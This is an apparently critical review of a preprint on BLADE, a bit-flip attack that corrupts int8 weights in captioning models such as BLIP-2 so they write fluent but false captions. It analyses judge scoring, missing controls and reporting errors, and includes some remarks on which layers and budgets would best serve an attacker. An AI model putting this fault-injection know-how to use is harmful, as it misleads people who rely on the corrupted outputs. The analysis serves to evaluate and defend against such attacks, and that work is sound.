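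The gates also have a drawback, because they can reject captions that are fluent but completely false. If the attacked model described the couple on the bench as "a dog running along a beach", the caption would probably score zero for failing to preserve the baseline's structure. That makes sense for a defender who can compare it with the old caption, but a person using the captioner normally sees only the new one and can't tell how much it has changed.

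### The minimum for bad baselines

A rule in the paper's supplement conflicts with the zero score for unchanged captions. If the baseline's faithfulness (F0) is below 40 and the judge counts at most one edit, the drift score must be at least 100 − F0. An unchanged caption with an F0 of 20 would therefore get at least 80 points under this rule, but zero under the main paper's settings.

Haider and colleagues don't explain which rule takes precedence, but their results suggest that the zero does. With a single flip, AttentionBreaker's drift score on BLIP-base averaged only 1.71 over what should be 100 photographs. Each caption that qualified for the minimum would have added more than 0.6 to that average, so at most two can have received it. More than two of the baselines were probably that bad, since the average misdirection was above 25.

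Even so, the minimum would apply to captions with one changed word, whether or not the new word is better. If the intact model called a dog a cat and a flip corrected the mistake, the corrected caption could receive 80 points. Five such cases among 100 photographs would raise the average by more than three points, a fifth of BLADE's typical score.

### Five judges, two levels of scores

Haider and colleagues repeated the scoring with four other VLMs to check whether the results depended on GPT-4o-mini. They again used BLIP-2 with OPT-6.7B on Flickr8k. The table shows the averages for BLADE at 20 flips.

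| Judge | Drift score | Misdirection | Subtlety | Syntax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.44 | 20.85 | 87.15 | 96.30 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 15.49 | 19.90 | 91.45 | 98.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.95 | 31.20 | 79.20 | 98.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.77 | 8.40 | 20.65 | 89.90 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 4.05 | 8.60 | 55.65 | 68.90 |

Across all flip budgets, the GPT and Gemini judges give scores between 14 and 18, and the other two give scores between 3 and 5. The judges agree much more on which attack ranks first. BLADE has the highest drift score in 52 of the 55 comparisons (five judges at 11 budgets each). One exception comes from the main judge, GPT-4o-mini, which gave PBS 15.75 and BLADE 15.47 at a single flip. The order of the other attacks is less stable. At 20 flips, PBS ranks second with GPT-4o-mini and last with Gemini.

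Haider and colleagues suggest that models with 7 billion parameters may lack the capacity for such fine-grained scoring. The individual ratings point to a more specific problem, as Qwen seems to have read the subtlety scale backward. At 20 flips, it gave the highest subtlety, 65, to PBS, whose captions are often repetitive or nonsensical, and the lowest, 9, to AttentionBreaker, which left most captions unchanged. GPT-4o-mini ranked all four attacks in the opposite order. At Qwen's average ratings, the subtlety term adds only 2.6 points to a BLADE caption's score, compared with 11.8 at GPT-4o-mini's.

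DeepSeek's average syntax rating for BLADE is below 70, the gate's cutoff for setting a score to zero, so many captions probably scored zero for that reason alone. DeepSeek also seems to have hardly used the misdirection scale. For random flips, its average was exactly zero at 10 of the 11 budgets, while GPT-4o-mini's averages were between 13 and 18.

Both failures are consistent with a weak judge, but neither shows that size is the cause. The two small models also differ from the others in their developers and training, and the prompt requires a reply with 17 separate fields in a fixed format. Running a larger version of Qwen2.5-VL with the same prompt, or giving the small model one question at a time, would help separate these explanations.

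Agreement among the three larger judges is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all apply the same formula, with the same reward for harmless edits. They also disagree sharply about gibberish. For PBS with five flips, GPT-4o-mini rated the syntax at 93, GPT-4.1-mini at 45 and Gemini at 35. GPT-4o-mini, the judge used for the main results, was the most lenient. Its syntax gate can have caught few broken sentences, so the structure gate had to catch most of them. But GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini also gave high syntax ratings to BLADE's own captions.

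Haider and colleagues report no human ratings of these captions, so we can't tell whether 16 or 4 is closer to the damage a person would perceive.

### How far a VLM judge can be trusted

Small models can judge captions well. Zhang and colleagues tested three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, all newer than Qwen2.5-VL, on recent collections of human ratings. When these judges were also given human reference captions, they ranked first on two of the test sets. They agreed with individual human ratings more closely than the average of the other raters did, even after the researchers excluded the captions with the lowest score. However, the task was simpler than BLADE's, because each judge gave only a single rating from 0 to 9. The researchers averaged the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, instead of taking the digit the model would have printed.

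Flickr8k comes with human ratings that could have been used to check the judge. According to *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (2025), a survey of caption metrics, one set contains about 17,000 ratings of 5,664 image-caption pairs on a scale from 1 to 4. The usual measure of agreement is Kendall's τ, which compares how often the judge and the human raters put two captions in the same order with how often they put them in opposite orders. Multiplied by 100, it is near 100 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. *EXPERT* (2025), which introduces its own caption metric, reports 54.3 for GPT-4o on Flickr8k.

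Even a metric that agrees well with human scores on such a benchmark would be largely untested on captions like BLADE's, which usually fit the image in most respects but get one detail wrong. Many captions in a typical benchmark plainly belong to another image. Zhang and colleagues calculated that about 70 percent of the best metric's agreement with human scores on Polaris, a recent benchmark, comes from spotting the captions that people scored lowest. *BEiTScore* (2026), which presents a metric that needs less computation, likewise argues that these benchmarks mostly test whether a short caption fits the image as a whole.

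Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, tested judges on errors of that kind. They took good answers to questions about images and inserted mistakes, such as a different number of dogs or the wrong breed, and people checked each change. The judges were four models far stronger than GPT-4o-mini, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When they scored one answer at a time, they gave 25 to 48 percent of the flawed answers the same score as the correct version, depending on the model and the prompt. When they compared the two answers directly, they failed to prefer the correct one in 12 to 23 percent of cases.

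When judges scored one answer at a time, harmless edits also changed the score in half to three quarters of cases, although it should have stayed the same. BLADE's formula counts a fall in faithfulness but ignores a rise, so such noise can only add points. If a judge rates a harmless rewording ten points too low half the time and ten points too high the other half, the errors cancel in a plain average, but under BLADE's formula the rewording gains 2.5 points on average.

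BLADE's judge receives both captions together, which probably makes the difference easier to detect. But the prompt labels them "original" and "adversarial", which may bias the judge toward finding harm. Khan and colleagues ran each direct comparison in both orders to cancel out any position bias. A simple control for BLADE would be to submit two accurate human-written captions of the same photograph under these labels. Their drift score would show how many points the procedure awards when no attack has taken place.

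Judges agree more closely with people on simpler questions. In *VRIQ* (2026), a study of visual puzzles, GPT-5.2 judged whether descriptions had correctly identified what was in the image, and it agreed with human annotators on 92.8 percent of 1,045 descriptions. GPT-4o did less well at naming types of error in *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026), which tested descriptions of scientific figures. It flagged every description in which people had found an accuracy error, but the published results imply that about a quarter of its accuracy flags were false alarms. Neither study used everyday photographs, so the judges' error rates may differ on Flickr8k.

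Comparisons between captioners or attacks scored by the same judge are more reliable than the absolute scores. *CapProbe* (2026) had three language models answer questions about images using only the captions. The captioners' accuracy varied substantially with the answering model, mainly because some models declined to answer more often, but the three captioners ranked in the same order each time. Similarly, BLADE keeps its lead over the other attacks in nearly every comparison when the judge changes, but its drift score depends heavily on the judge.

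## Which captioning models have been attacked, and how much did their captions change?

Haider and colleagues attacked four captioners, all from 2022 or 2023. Their main experiments cover BLIP-base and the versions of BLIP-2 built on OPT-2.7B and OPT-6.7B, and a supplementary test covers GIT-base, a small captioner from Microsoft. Their study is a preprint, and no other group seems to have repeated the experiments or published another bit-flip study of captioners.

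### The experiment

The team used the top 100 photographs from each of the Flickr8k test set and the COCO validation set, presumably in file order. For each photograph, they loaded a fresh copy of the model, recorded its baseline caption, ran the attack and had GPT-4o-mini judge the result, using the photograph's first human caption in the dataset as the reference. They tested budgets of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 flips, and ran random flips, PBS and AttentionBreaker with the same budgets. In the main experiments, every flip was in the model's last two cross-attention layers.

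Each attack therefore produced 1,100 captions per model and dataset, but from only 100 different photographs. The paper lists a single random seed and gives no error estimates. A share near 50 percent, measured on 100 photographs, has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so small differences between attacks could be due to chance.

The attacks also differ greatly in cost. These are the average runtimes for OPT-6.7B on an Nvidia A100, a data-center graphics processor:

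| Attack | Seconds per photograph | Time for 100 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 6 | 10 minutes |
| PBS | 242 | 6.7 hours |
| BLADE | 321 | 8.9 hours |
| AttentionBreaker | 832 | 23.1 hours |

In the time BLADE spends on one photograph, an attacker could try 53 sets of random flips and keep the most damaging one. This would be a stronger baseline than a single random set, but the paper doesn't include it.

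### Scores by model and attack

The next table gives the drift score, averaged over the 11 budgets.

| Captioner and photographs | BLADE | Random flips | PBS | AttentionBreaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-base, Flickr8k | 16.0 | 11.9 | 6.8 | 3.7 |
| BLIP-2 OPT-2.7B, Flickr8k | 17.1 | 10.8 | 7.1 | 5.4 |
| BLIP-2 OPT-6.7B, Flickr8k | 15.7 | 7.8 | 10.6 | 5.9 |
| BLIP-2 OPT-6.7B, COCO | 18.4 | 12.9 | 10.6 | 4.6 |
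| BLIP-base, flips anywhere in the model, Flickr8k | 20.0 | 12.1 | 7.3 | 3.1 |
| GIT-base, Flickr8k | 19.9 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

The team shows scores for BLIP-base and OPT-2.7B on COCO only in graphs. The figures for flips anywhere in BLIP-base come from the comparison of all four attacks. Another table in the supplement is labeled as BLADE's results on the entire model but repeats the numbers for random flips, apparently by mistake.

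Larger models were not clearly easier or harder to disturb. The experiment was unlikely to show an effect of size, because the two versions of BLIP-2 differ mainly in their language backbone and the attack flipped bits only in the Q-Former.

BLADE scored higher on GIT-base than on BLIP-base at every budget. Haider and colleagues conclude that the attack doesn't depend on features specific to the BLIP family. This would be more convincing if they had also run random flips on GIT-base or reported how many of its captions stayed the same. The judge rated the attacked captions 61 for faithfulness on GIT-base and 67 on BLIP-base. Without a rating of the intact captions, we can't tell whether the attack did more damage to GIT-base or GIT-base describes pictures less well even without an attack.

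### BLADE's lead over the other attacks

According to the paper's introduction, BLADE's score is 2.4 times that of PBS, 2.37 times that of AttentionBreaker and 1.6 times that of random flips. These ratios fit the results on OPT-2.7B with Flickr8k, but the AttentionBreaker ratio matches only the single-flip result, and the average over all budgets would give 3.2. With Flickr8k, BLADE's score ranges from 1.3 times that of random flips on BLIP-base to twice that of random flips on OPT-6.7B.

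Haider and colleagues also write that BLADE has the highest score at every flip budget, which is true of the two tests in the main paper. In GPT-4o-mini's scores in the supplement, however, PBS has the highest score in four cases, all with one or two flips. Two of the differences are small. PBS scored 15.75 and BLADE 15.47 on OPT-6.7B with one flip, and PBS scored 16.93 and BLADE 16.15 on BLIP-base with two. The other two are from the test with flips anywhere in BLIP-base, where PBS scored 28.99 with one flip and 30.75 with two, while BLADE scored 19.71 and 18.84.

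It's odd that PBS, the 2019 attack, wins by such a margin, because it is supposed to produce gibberish. Its scores in that test fall to 12.5 at three flips, 3.9 at four and zero from 40 flips on. With one or two flips, the model apparently still writes sentences, and many of them are wrong. The judge rated the faithfulness of PBS's captions at 52 after one flip and 40 after two, compared with 58 for BLADE in both cases. An attacker who wanted fluent but false captions might do better to run PBS and stop after one or two flips.

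This result needs checking with another judge, because GPT-4o-mini scored PBS's broken sentences leniently. On OPT-6.7B, it gave PBS 15.75 points at one flip, while GPT-4.1-mini gave the same captions only 8.37. A similar drop on the whole of BLIP-base would put PBS below BLADE there too, but the team used the other judges only for OPT-6.7B.

### One flip or a hundred

BLADE's score barely changes with the flip budget.

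| Captioner and photographs | 1 flip | 5 flips | 20 flips | 100 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-base, Flickr8k | 16.82 | 16.94 | 16.02 | 15.24 |
| BLIP-2 OPT-2.7B, Flickr8k | 17.38 | 18.12 | 17.89 | 15.68 |
| BLIP-2 OPT-6.7B, Flickr8k | 15.47 | 15.16 | 16.44 | 16.24 |
| BLIP-2 OPT-6.7B, COCO | 17.43 | 18.04 | 19.21 | 19.09 |
| BLIP-base, flips anywhere in the model, Flickr8k | 19.71 | 19.66 | 20.44 | 19.62 |

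The most likely reason is that the stopping rule or the ten-round limit ends the search before it uses up the larger budgets. DeepSeek's ratings support this explanation. On OPT-6.7B, its averages for BLADE are identical at 60, 80 and 100 flips on every scale, which would be very unlikely if the captions differed much. The team recorded how many bits each attack flipped and where, but the paper doesn't include this data.

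If the captions at those three budgets were the same, GPT-4o-mini's scores for them (16.21, 15.40 and 16.24) differed only by chance. A lead of less than one point, such as PBS's two narrow wins, could therefore be noise.

In the last row of the table, where flips could land anywhere in BLIP-base, the drift score stayed flat even though more flips made the captions much worse. Between 1 and 100 flips, the captions' faithfulness fell from 58 to 35 and misdirection rose from 34 to 63. The average rating for preserved structure dropped from 81 to 48, below the cutoff of 50, so many of the worst captions probably received a drift score of zero.

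### How many captions changed, and how badly

An exact match is easier to interpret than a judge's score, so the percentages below are the shares of captions that matched the baseline word for word, pooled over all budgets.

| Captioner and photographs | BLADE | Random flips | PBS | AttentionBreaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-base, Flickr8k | 33.7% | 43.3% | 4.6% | 86.4% |
| BLIP-base, COCO | 34.2% | 31.0% | 3.2% | 81.9% |
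| BLIP-2 OPT-2.7B, Flickr8k | 26.6% | 53.0% | 9.3% | 76.5% |
| BLIP-2 OPT-2.7B, COCO | 34.8% | 54.1% | 5.9% | 72.9% |
| BLIP-2 OPT-6.7B, Flickr8k | 31.4% | 68.6% | 10.2% | 76.2% |
| BLIP-2 OPT-6.7B, COCO | 18.4% | 48.0% | 9.4% | 76.1% |

BLADE changed about 70 percent of captions overall, and random flips changed about half. The exception is BLIP-base on COCO, where random flips changed slightly more captions than BLADE did.

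These shares allow the same estimate of points per changed caption as before, with unchanged captions counted as zero. For OPT-2.7B on Flickr8k, BLADE's mean score is 17.07 and it changed 73.45 percent of captions. The mean for random flips is 10.78, with 47 percent changed. Dividing one by the other gives

BLADE: 17.07 / 0.7345 = 23.2 points per changed caption

Random flips: 10.78 / 0.47 = 22.9 points per changed caption.

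Here too, BLADE's measured advantage comes from changing more captions. The table gives the same calculation for the other tests, along with the average faithfulness of all captions after the attack, changed or not.

| Captioner and photographs | Points per changed caption, BLADE | Points per changed caption, random | Faithfulness, BLADE | Faithfulness, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-base, Flickr8k | 24.1 | 20.9 | 67.5 | 66.7 |
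| BLIP-2 OPT-2.7B, Flickr8k | 23.2 | 22.9 | 77.6 | 81.7 |
| BLIP-2 OPT-6.7B, Flickr8k | 22.9 | 24.7 | 71.9 | 78.3 |
| BLIP-2 OPT-6.7B, COCO | 22.5 | 24.7 | 83.2 | 84.2 |

Only on BLIP-base was BLADE clearly ahead, by three points, although the captions after random flips were marginally less faithful to the pictures. More of the random captions had probably lost too much of their structure to score at all. (The faithfulness average for random flips on OPT-6.7B with Flickr8k leaves out the two-flip budget, because the published ratings for that budget are identical to those for COCO and look like a copying error.)

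BLADE's lead over random flips was modest on faithfulness, the simplest of the ratings. On COCO, BLADE's drift score was 5.5 points higher than that of random flips, but its captions were only one point less faithful. On Flickr8k with BLIP-2, the faithfulness gap was four to six points. In every test, most of what the attacked model wrote still fitted the photograph.

### What the changed captions look like

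Haider and colleagues show three photographs with the captions from all four attacks. For the photograph of a couple on a bench, random flips and AttentionBreaker left the caption unchanged, and PBS produced a long string of noise. Only BLADE produced a fluent but wrong caption, changing "two people" to "a man". Its other two changes are milder, since "ledge" might pass for a loose description of a wall and "in his lap" adds a detail.

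Across the six combinations of model and dataset, BLADE changed about 4,600 captions, so three hand-picked examples can't show what is typical. The judge's risk ratings suggest that most of the changes were minor. In the four tests with flips in the last two cross-attention layers, BLADE's average rating was between 14 and 20 at every budget, while a wrong minor attribute would rate 40. Those averages include unchanged captions, but even doubled, they would be at most 40.

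The team also computed CIDEr and three other standard caption metrics for every attacked photograph but did not report the results. Although such metrics have weaknesses, the results would have allowed a comparison with the large literature on altered images.

### Why would a single random flip change so many captions?

The results for random flips are hard to reconcile with what random flips normally do. The drift score for OPT-2.7B on Flickr8k was 10.79 after one random flip, almost the same as the average over all budgets. At 22.9 points per changed caption, about 47 percent of the captions must have changed after flipping just one of the roughly 53 million bits in two layers. Yet three in eight such flips hit one of a weight's three lowest bits and change the weight by at most four of its 255 steps.

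The published drift score does not rise with more random flips. It is 11.06 for five flips and 10.30 for 100. If one random flip really changed 47 percent of captions, five independent flips would change about 96 percent, and the drift score would double to about 22. Results for random flips are also flat in the other tests.

The open judges, Qwen and DeepSeek, ran at a temperature of zero, so they should give the same captions the same ratings each time. For random flips on OPT-6.7B, Qwen's average faithfulness rating was 75.95 at all ten budgets from 1 to 80 flips, and DeepSeek's was 81.00 at all ten. The captions were therefore probably almost the same whether the team flipped one bit or 80. Yet nearly a third of them differed from the baseline, so something other than the number of flips must have caused the difference.

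*Rotated Robustness* (2026), which proposes a defense for language models, reports a quite different pattern for random flips. It tested int8 weights in OPT-125M, a small relative of BLIP-2's language backbone, by flipping three in every 10,000 weight bits at random, or roughly 200,000 bits. Severe failures were rare, and in representative cases the paper traced the collapse to individual bits. From these results, one would expect random flips to have no effect most of the time and occasionally cause a severe failure, but the captioners show a steady rate of small changes.

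The published procedure suggests some possible causes, though all of them are inferences:

- **Rounding.** In the algorithm, the model writes its baseline caption after the conversion to int8. The description of the experiments only mentions restoring a fresh checkpoint and producing a baseline caption. If the baseline came from the model before conversion, rounding alone could have changed the wording. It shifts nearly all of the 6.7 million weights in the two layers by up to half a step. Taken together as one vector, these shifts are about six times as long as the change from flipping a single sign bit.
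- **Decoding.** The baseline may have come from greedy decoding or the top-ranked beam, and the attacked caption from another rule. A different rule can produce a different sentence from identical weights.
- **The random seed.** With a fixed seed, the first random flip may have been the same at every budget. If that bit happened to be a sensitive one, later flips may have added little. This would have to have happened in several tests, which makes it less likely than the other two causes.

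AttentionBreaker left 73 to 86 percent of captions unchanged, so if every attack used the same baseline and decoding steps, rounding and decoding can't explain changes to much more than a quarter of captions. Random flips changed 47 percent of captions on OPT-2.7B and 57 percent on BLIP-base with Flickr8k. Either the flips themselves caused the remaining changes, even though the scores stayed flat, or the attacks used different decoding steps. The paper doesn't say how the rival attacks selected their final captions.

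### The missing control

BLADE's algorithm specifies that the search takes whichever of three beams has the highest J. Suppose no bit has changed and the baseline is the top-ranked beam. If J were unrelated to the model's own ranking, one of the two lower beams would have the highest J in two photographs out of three. The search would then accept that beam's caption as an improvement, and the judge would receive a changed caption even though the model was intact.

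BLADE changed between 65 and 69 percent of captions in four of the six combinations, and 73 and 82 percent in the other two. The match with two thirds may be a coincidence, since real beams are often near copies and J is probably not independent of the model's ranking. But alternative beams usually differ from the first by a word or a short phrase, as the published BLADE captions do. The selection would also help explain why the flip budget and the weight on fluency made little difference.

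A control run without bit flips would show how many captions change for other reasons. The team could convert each model to int8, caption the same photographs with the same three beams, and select the caption with the highest J. The flips would account for most of BLADE's effect if 5 percent of captions changed in this run, but only a small part if 60 percent did. The experiment needs no search, so it would take minutes. Haider and colleagues link to a code repository, and its decoding settings could already rule out some of the explanations.

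Zero-flip controls exist in related work. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* converted the targeted weights to int8 and back in both the intact and attacked models, and the only other step was the flip in the attacked model. Any difference between their results must then come from the flipped bit. The study measured how accurately VLMs answered questions about images in a word or short phrase.

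A second study from the same group, *RegionAlign* (Wang, Larson and colleagues, 2026), shows that a model's outputs can shift without any fault. Wang and colleagues changed the order in which a model's weights are stored and adjusted the connected layers to match, which in exact arithmetic leaves the model's function unchanged. On a set of questions that require outside knowledge, the VLM SmolVLM scored 58.0 in the original order and between 56.6 and 58.8 in the reordered copies, with no bits flipped. This is probably because computers round intermediate results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change which of two closely scored words the model picks. Before the attack, Wang and colleagues discarded any reordering that changed the task score by more than two points.

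Captions are more sensitive to such shifts than scores are, because changing a single word counts as a different caption. Deterministic decoding makes a caption repeatable only if the number format, the order of the arithmetic and the selection rule also stay the same, so an experiment that compares captions word for word has to hold all of these constant.

### One search per photograph

The team loaded a fresh model for each photograph, so they measured each set of flips only on the picture the attack had chosen it for. A real fault stays in memory while the model captions other pictures, until someone reloads the weights. The 20 flips that replace the couple on the bench with a man could leave all other captions intact, or they could garble half of them, which users would soon notice.

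Searching separately for each photograph also gives BLADE an advantage that a real attacker would rarely have. Over 100 photographs, it finds up to 100 sets of flips, each fitted to one picture and one human caption. The mean drift score averages the results from these different sets, so it doesn't describe how any single damaged captioner behaves.

Wang and colleagues designed their question-answering tests to avoid this problem. They selected the flips on 128 pairs of images and questions, then measured the damage on 256 pairs with different images. A captioning study could do the same with little extra work by keeping each set of flips from the existing experiment, captioning the other 99 photographs with the damaged model, and comparing the results with a zero-flip run. Searching for one set of flips that raises J on many photographs at once would also be worthwhile, and is closer to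 what PBS originally did with batches of images. Nobody seems to have tried either on a captioner.

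## Which parts of the model are most sensitive?

The two cross-attention layers that BLADE targeted in BLIP-base hold about two percent of the model's weights. Haider and colleagues also ran the attack on five larger groups of weights in the same model, again with photographs from Flickr8k. The table gives their published drift scores, with one exception. For the last two cross-attention layers at 100 flips, they list 14.73 in their comparison of weight groups, but their comparison of the four attacks gives that score for 80 flips and 15.24 for 100, so the table uses 15.24.

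| Weights under attack | 1 flip | 5 flips | 20 flips | 100 flips | Captions unchanged | Seconds per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last two decoder cross-attention layers | 16.82 | 16.94 | 16.02 | 15.24 | 33.73% | 77 |
| All decoder cross-attention layers | 16.90 | 16.20 | 17.39 | 13.79 | 31.75% | 120 |
| Encoder self-attention layers | 18.24 | 17.60 | 19.91 | 16.69 | 28.25% | 227 |
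| All attention layers | 16.02 | 17.80 | 20.31 | 18.41 | 28.25% | 228 |
| All linear layers | 17.02 | 20.68 | 23.13 | 19.83 | 14.50% | 465 |
| Entire model, as published | 12.30 | 12.67 | 11.45 | 12.82 | 11.91% | 402 |

Linear layers multiply their input by a matrix of weights. They include the weight matrices inside attention layers and those in the feed-forward layers between them. Attacking all of them with 20 flips gave BLADE its highest drift score in the study, seven points above its score for the last two cross-attention layers. But the search took six times as long, and with a single flip the lead was only 0.2 points.

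The shares of unchanged captions are not quite comparable, because two of them probably cover all 11 budgets and the others only four. With 100 photographs and four budgets, every share should be a multiple of 0.25 percent, but 33.73 and 11.91 percent are not. They match 371 and 131 captions out of 1,100, the total for 100 photographs at 11 budgets.

### The cost in sentence structure

The higher score for linear layers came with much larger changes to the sentences. The next table shows the judge's average ratings for faithfulness to the image and preserved structure. Its last three rows come from the comparison of the four attacks.

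| Attack and weights | Faithfulness, 1 flip | 20 flips | 100 flips | Structure, 1 flip | 20 flips | 100 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLADE, last two cross-attention layers | 65.0 | 67.3 | 67.5 | 88.0 | 88.5 | 89.7 |
| BLADE, all decoder cross-attention | 64.9 | 65.8 | 68.8 | 87.5 | 88.0 | 88.5 |
| BLADE, encoder self-attention | 64.8 | 62.9 | 58.2 | 88.8 | 84.3 | 77.5 |
| BLADE, all attention layers | 66.4 | 63.8 | 57.4 | 86.8 | 84.3 | 79.0 |
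| BLADE, all linear layers | 62.0 | 46.6 | 44.0 | 77.0 | 58.8 | 55.0 |
| BLADE, entire model | 58.5 | 45.8 | 35.0 | 80.8 | 59.8 | 48.5 |
| Random flips, last two cross-attention layers | 66.0 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 81.5 | 81.3 | 83.0 |
| Random flips, entire model | 65.7 | 67.8 | 66.1 | 81.9 | 83.0 | 84.3 |

With 20 flips in the linear layers, the structure score averaged 58.75. Unchanged captions should score close to 100, which would put the average for changed captions at about 52. The drift score is zero when structure falls below 50, so many of these captions probably scored zero however wrong they were. The same calculation gives an average of about 83 for changed captions when the flips are in the last two cross-attention layers. Cross-attention would therefore be the better target for an attacker who wants the new caption to resemble the old one, and the linear layers would be better for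 one who only wants a false caption.

The faithfulness ratings also help show whether the flips themselves had an effect, which the missing zero-flip control would have tested. If BLADE's changes came only from its choice among three beams, adding flips should make no difference. Between 1 and 100 flips, however, faithfulness fell by almost seven points in the encoder's self-attention layers and by 18 in the linear layers, and the flips must be responsible for much of that. In the two cross-attention groups, faithfulness did not fall and stayed about level with the results for random flips. The main experiments on BLIP-base thus used the layers where BLADE shows the least evidence of an effect from the flips themselves.

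The last two cross-attention layers are still vulnerable. When PBS attacked only these layers, faithfulness fell to 48 after one flip and 14 after three. When it could flip bits anywhere in the model, the ratings were 52 and 16. The two layers evidently contain bits about as destructive as those PBS found elsewhere. BLADE's stopping rule and limited number of tests may keep it from reaching those bits.

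### Overlapping groups

Most of the groups are nested. The last two cross-attention layers are part of the decoder's cross-attention, which is part of the group of all attention layers, and so on up to the entire model. A perfect search would never do worse on its own objective when given more bits to choose from. If BLADE does worse with a larger group, the reason must be its imperfect search or the difference between its objective and the drift score.

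Attacking all attention layers produced nearly the same results as attacking only those in the encoder. The average drift score was 18.1 in both cases, and the share of unchanged captions was identical. Perhaps most of the bits that BLADE ranked highest were in the encoder, so adding the decoder's attention layers hardly changed the list of candidates.

Expanding the attack from all attention layers to all linear layers made a much larger difference, lowering faithfulness at 20 flips from 64 to 47. The additional weights are mainly in the feed-forward layers and may include the output layer, which computes the word scores. These weights seem to account for much of the extra damage, but Haider and colleagues did not attack them separately. Their unpublished logs of flip locations should show how many flips hit these weights.

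A test of sensitivity would also need groups of equal size. BLADE tests the same number of candidates per round whether it searches two layers or the whole network. A large group can therefore yield better candidates because BLADE has more extreme gradients to choose from, even if the group's average weight matters less.

### The error in the whole-model results

Haider and colleagues conclude that attacking every parameter works less well than concentrating on the linear layers. They base this on whole-model scores of 11 to 13, which are almost certainly not BLADE's. All 28 numbers (seven ratings at each of four budgets) match the results for random flips in their comparison of attacks on the entire model, where BLADE's scores were all close to 20.

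The labels in the comparison of attacks are probably the correct ones. The scores for random flips there are flat and average 12.1, close to the 11.9 for random flips in the last two cross-attention layers. As the budget grows, BLADE's misdirection ratings rise and its structure ratings fall, as they do for the linear layers. The whole-model runtime of 402 seconds also fits BLADE, since random flips take only a few seconds.

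With the corrected numbers, the average drift score over the four budgets is 19.9 for the entire model and 20.2 for the linear layers, a difference too small to support the conclusion. The linear layers still score 2.7 points higher at 20 flips, but the entire model scores 2.7 points higher at one flip. Attacking the entire model damaged faithfulness more at three of the four budgets, with a difference of nine points at 100 flips.

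### Which layers are "the last two"?

The main target, the final two cross-attention layers, is clearly defined only for BLIP-base. Its decoder has 12 layers, each with cross-attention, so the target is the cross-attention in layers 11 and 12.

In BLIP-2, only the Q-Former has cross-attention, in six of its 12 layers. Taken literally, BLADE describes an attack on the last two of those six. This reading is the basis for the earlier figure of 6.7 million weights under attack and for the argument that the experiment could reveal little about the size of the language backbone.

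Elsewhere, however, when Haider and colleagues describe their method, they say the attacked layers are typically the top decoder blocks and the language modeling head, which turns the decoder's output into word scores. In BLIP-2, both are part of OPT. When they compare judges on the OPT-6.7B results, they mention only "the last two layers". Code that selects the last two layers of the text decoder would flip bits in OPT, not in the Q-Former.

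If the bit flips were in the Q-Former, the language backbone was intact, so its captions would be expected to stay grammatical even when they described a slightly wrong scene. If the flips were in OPT, the attack damaged the component that generates the captions, yet changed their content without breaking their grammar. That would be more surprising, and it would also mean that the attacked component differed between the two sizes of BLIP-2.

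PBS also broke sentences on BLIP-base, where the target was certainly cross-attention, so its gibberish output doesn't show which reading is correct for BLIP-2. The paper alone is consistent with both, but a list of the weight matrices that the code selected would settle the question.

The problem is more serious for GIT-base. Haider and colleagues report attacking its last two decoder cross-attention layers, but the standard GIT decoder has none. In *GIT*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022) describe each decoder block as one self-attention layer and one feed-forward layer. The model joins the image and word vectors into a single sequence, and self-attention passes information between them. Wang and colleagues also tested a decoder with cross-attention. It did better with little training data, but the self-attention version, which they adopted, did better overall with large-scale training.

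The checkpoint that BLADE attacked appears to use the standard design. Its Hugging Face model card, *GIT (GenerativeImage2Text), base-sized*, describes a decoder that takes both image and text tokens and in which all image tokens can attend to one another. In the cross-attention version, the image tokens cannot exchange information inside the decoder.

The flips in GIT-base were therefore probably in its last two self-attention layers or its last two complete blocks. The results table's heading mentions only the last two layers, which could mean either. The experiment still suggests that BLADE can change captions outside the BLIP family, although the missing controls limit this conclusion. It does not support the researchers' suggestion that GIT's cross-attention layers are about as sensitive as BLIP's.

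### Where BLIP uses the image

Interpretability research, which studies how the parts of a network produce its output, provides independent evidence on which layers matter. If a few layers carry most of the information about the image, flips there might do the most damage to a caption's meaning. Two studies looked for such layers in a version of BLIP that answers questions about images. This version adds a text encoder, which reads the question and uses cross-attention to combine it with the image. A decoder then writes the answer from the encoder's output.

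Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, adapted causal tracing, a method for text-only language models, to BLIP. They asked the model about colors in photographs, such as the color of a cow, and recorded its internal state at each layer and word. Next they multiplied the image vectors by random noise, which led to wrong answers. Finally, they ran the model on the noisy image again but restored one of the recorded states, and measured how much of the correct answer's probability returned:

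Γ = (p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_intact − p_noisy).

Γ is the fraction of the probability lost to image noise that restoring a state recovers. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.8 with the intact image, 0.2 with the noisy one and 0.5 after the state is restored, Γ is 0.5. On average over 200 questions, only the last of the text encoder's 12 layers had a large effect. In the answer decoder, the effect was concentrated in the last three layers.

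Palit and colleagues suggest that BLIP may process image and text separately until the end, or that the final layers may override earlier ones that also contribute. The second explanation seems likely because a state restored in an early layer passes through later layers that draw on the noisy image again, so the benefit can disappear before it reaches the answer. A state restored in the last layer avoids this problem.

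Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, criticize the use of random noise because it gives the model image vectors unlike any it normally processes. They instead replaced the photograph with one that differed in a single detail, such as a goat rather than a puppy lying on grass. Then they restored parts of the original run and measured how far the model's preference shifted back toward the correct answer. Only the last feed-forward layers of the text encoder stood out when they used noise, but the middle layers also mattered when they used the paired photographs.

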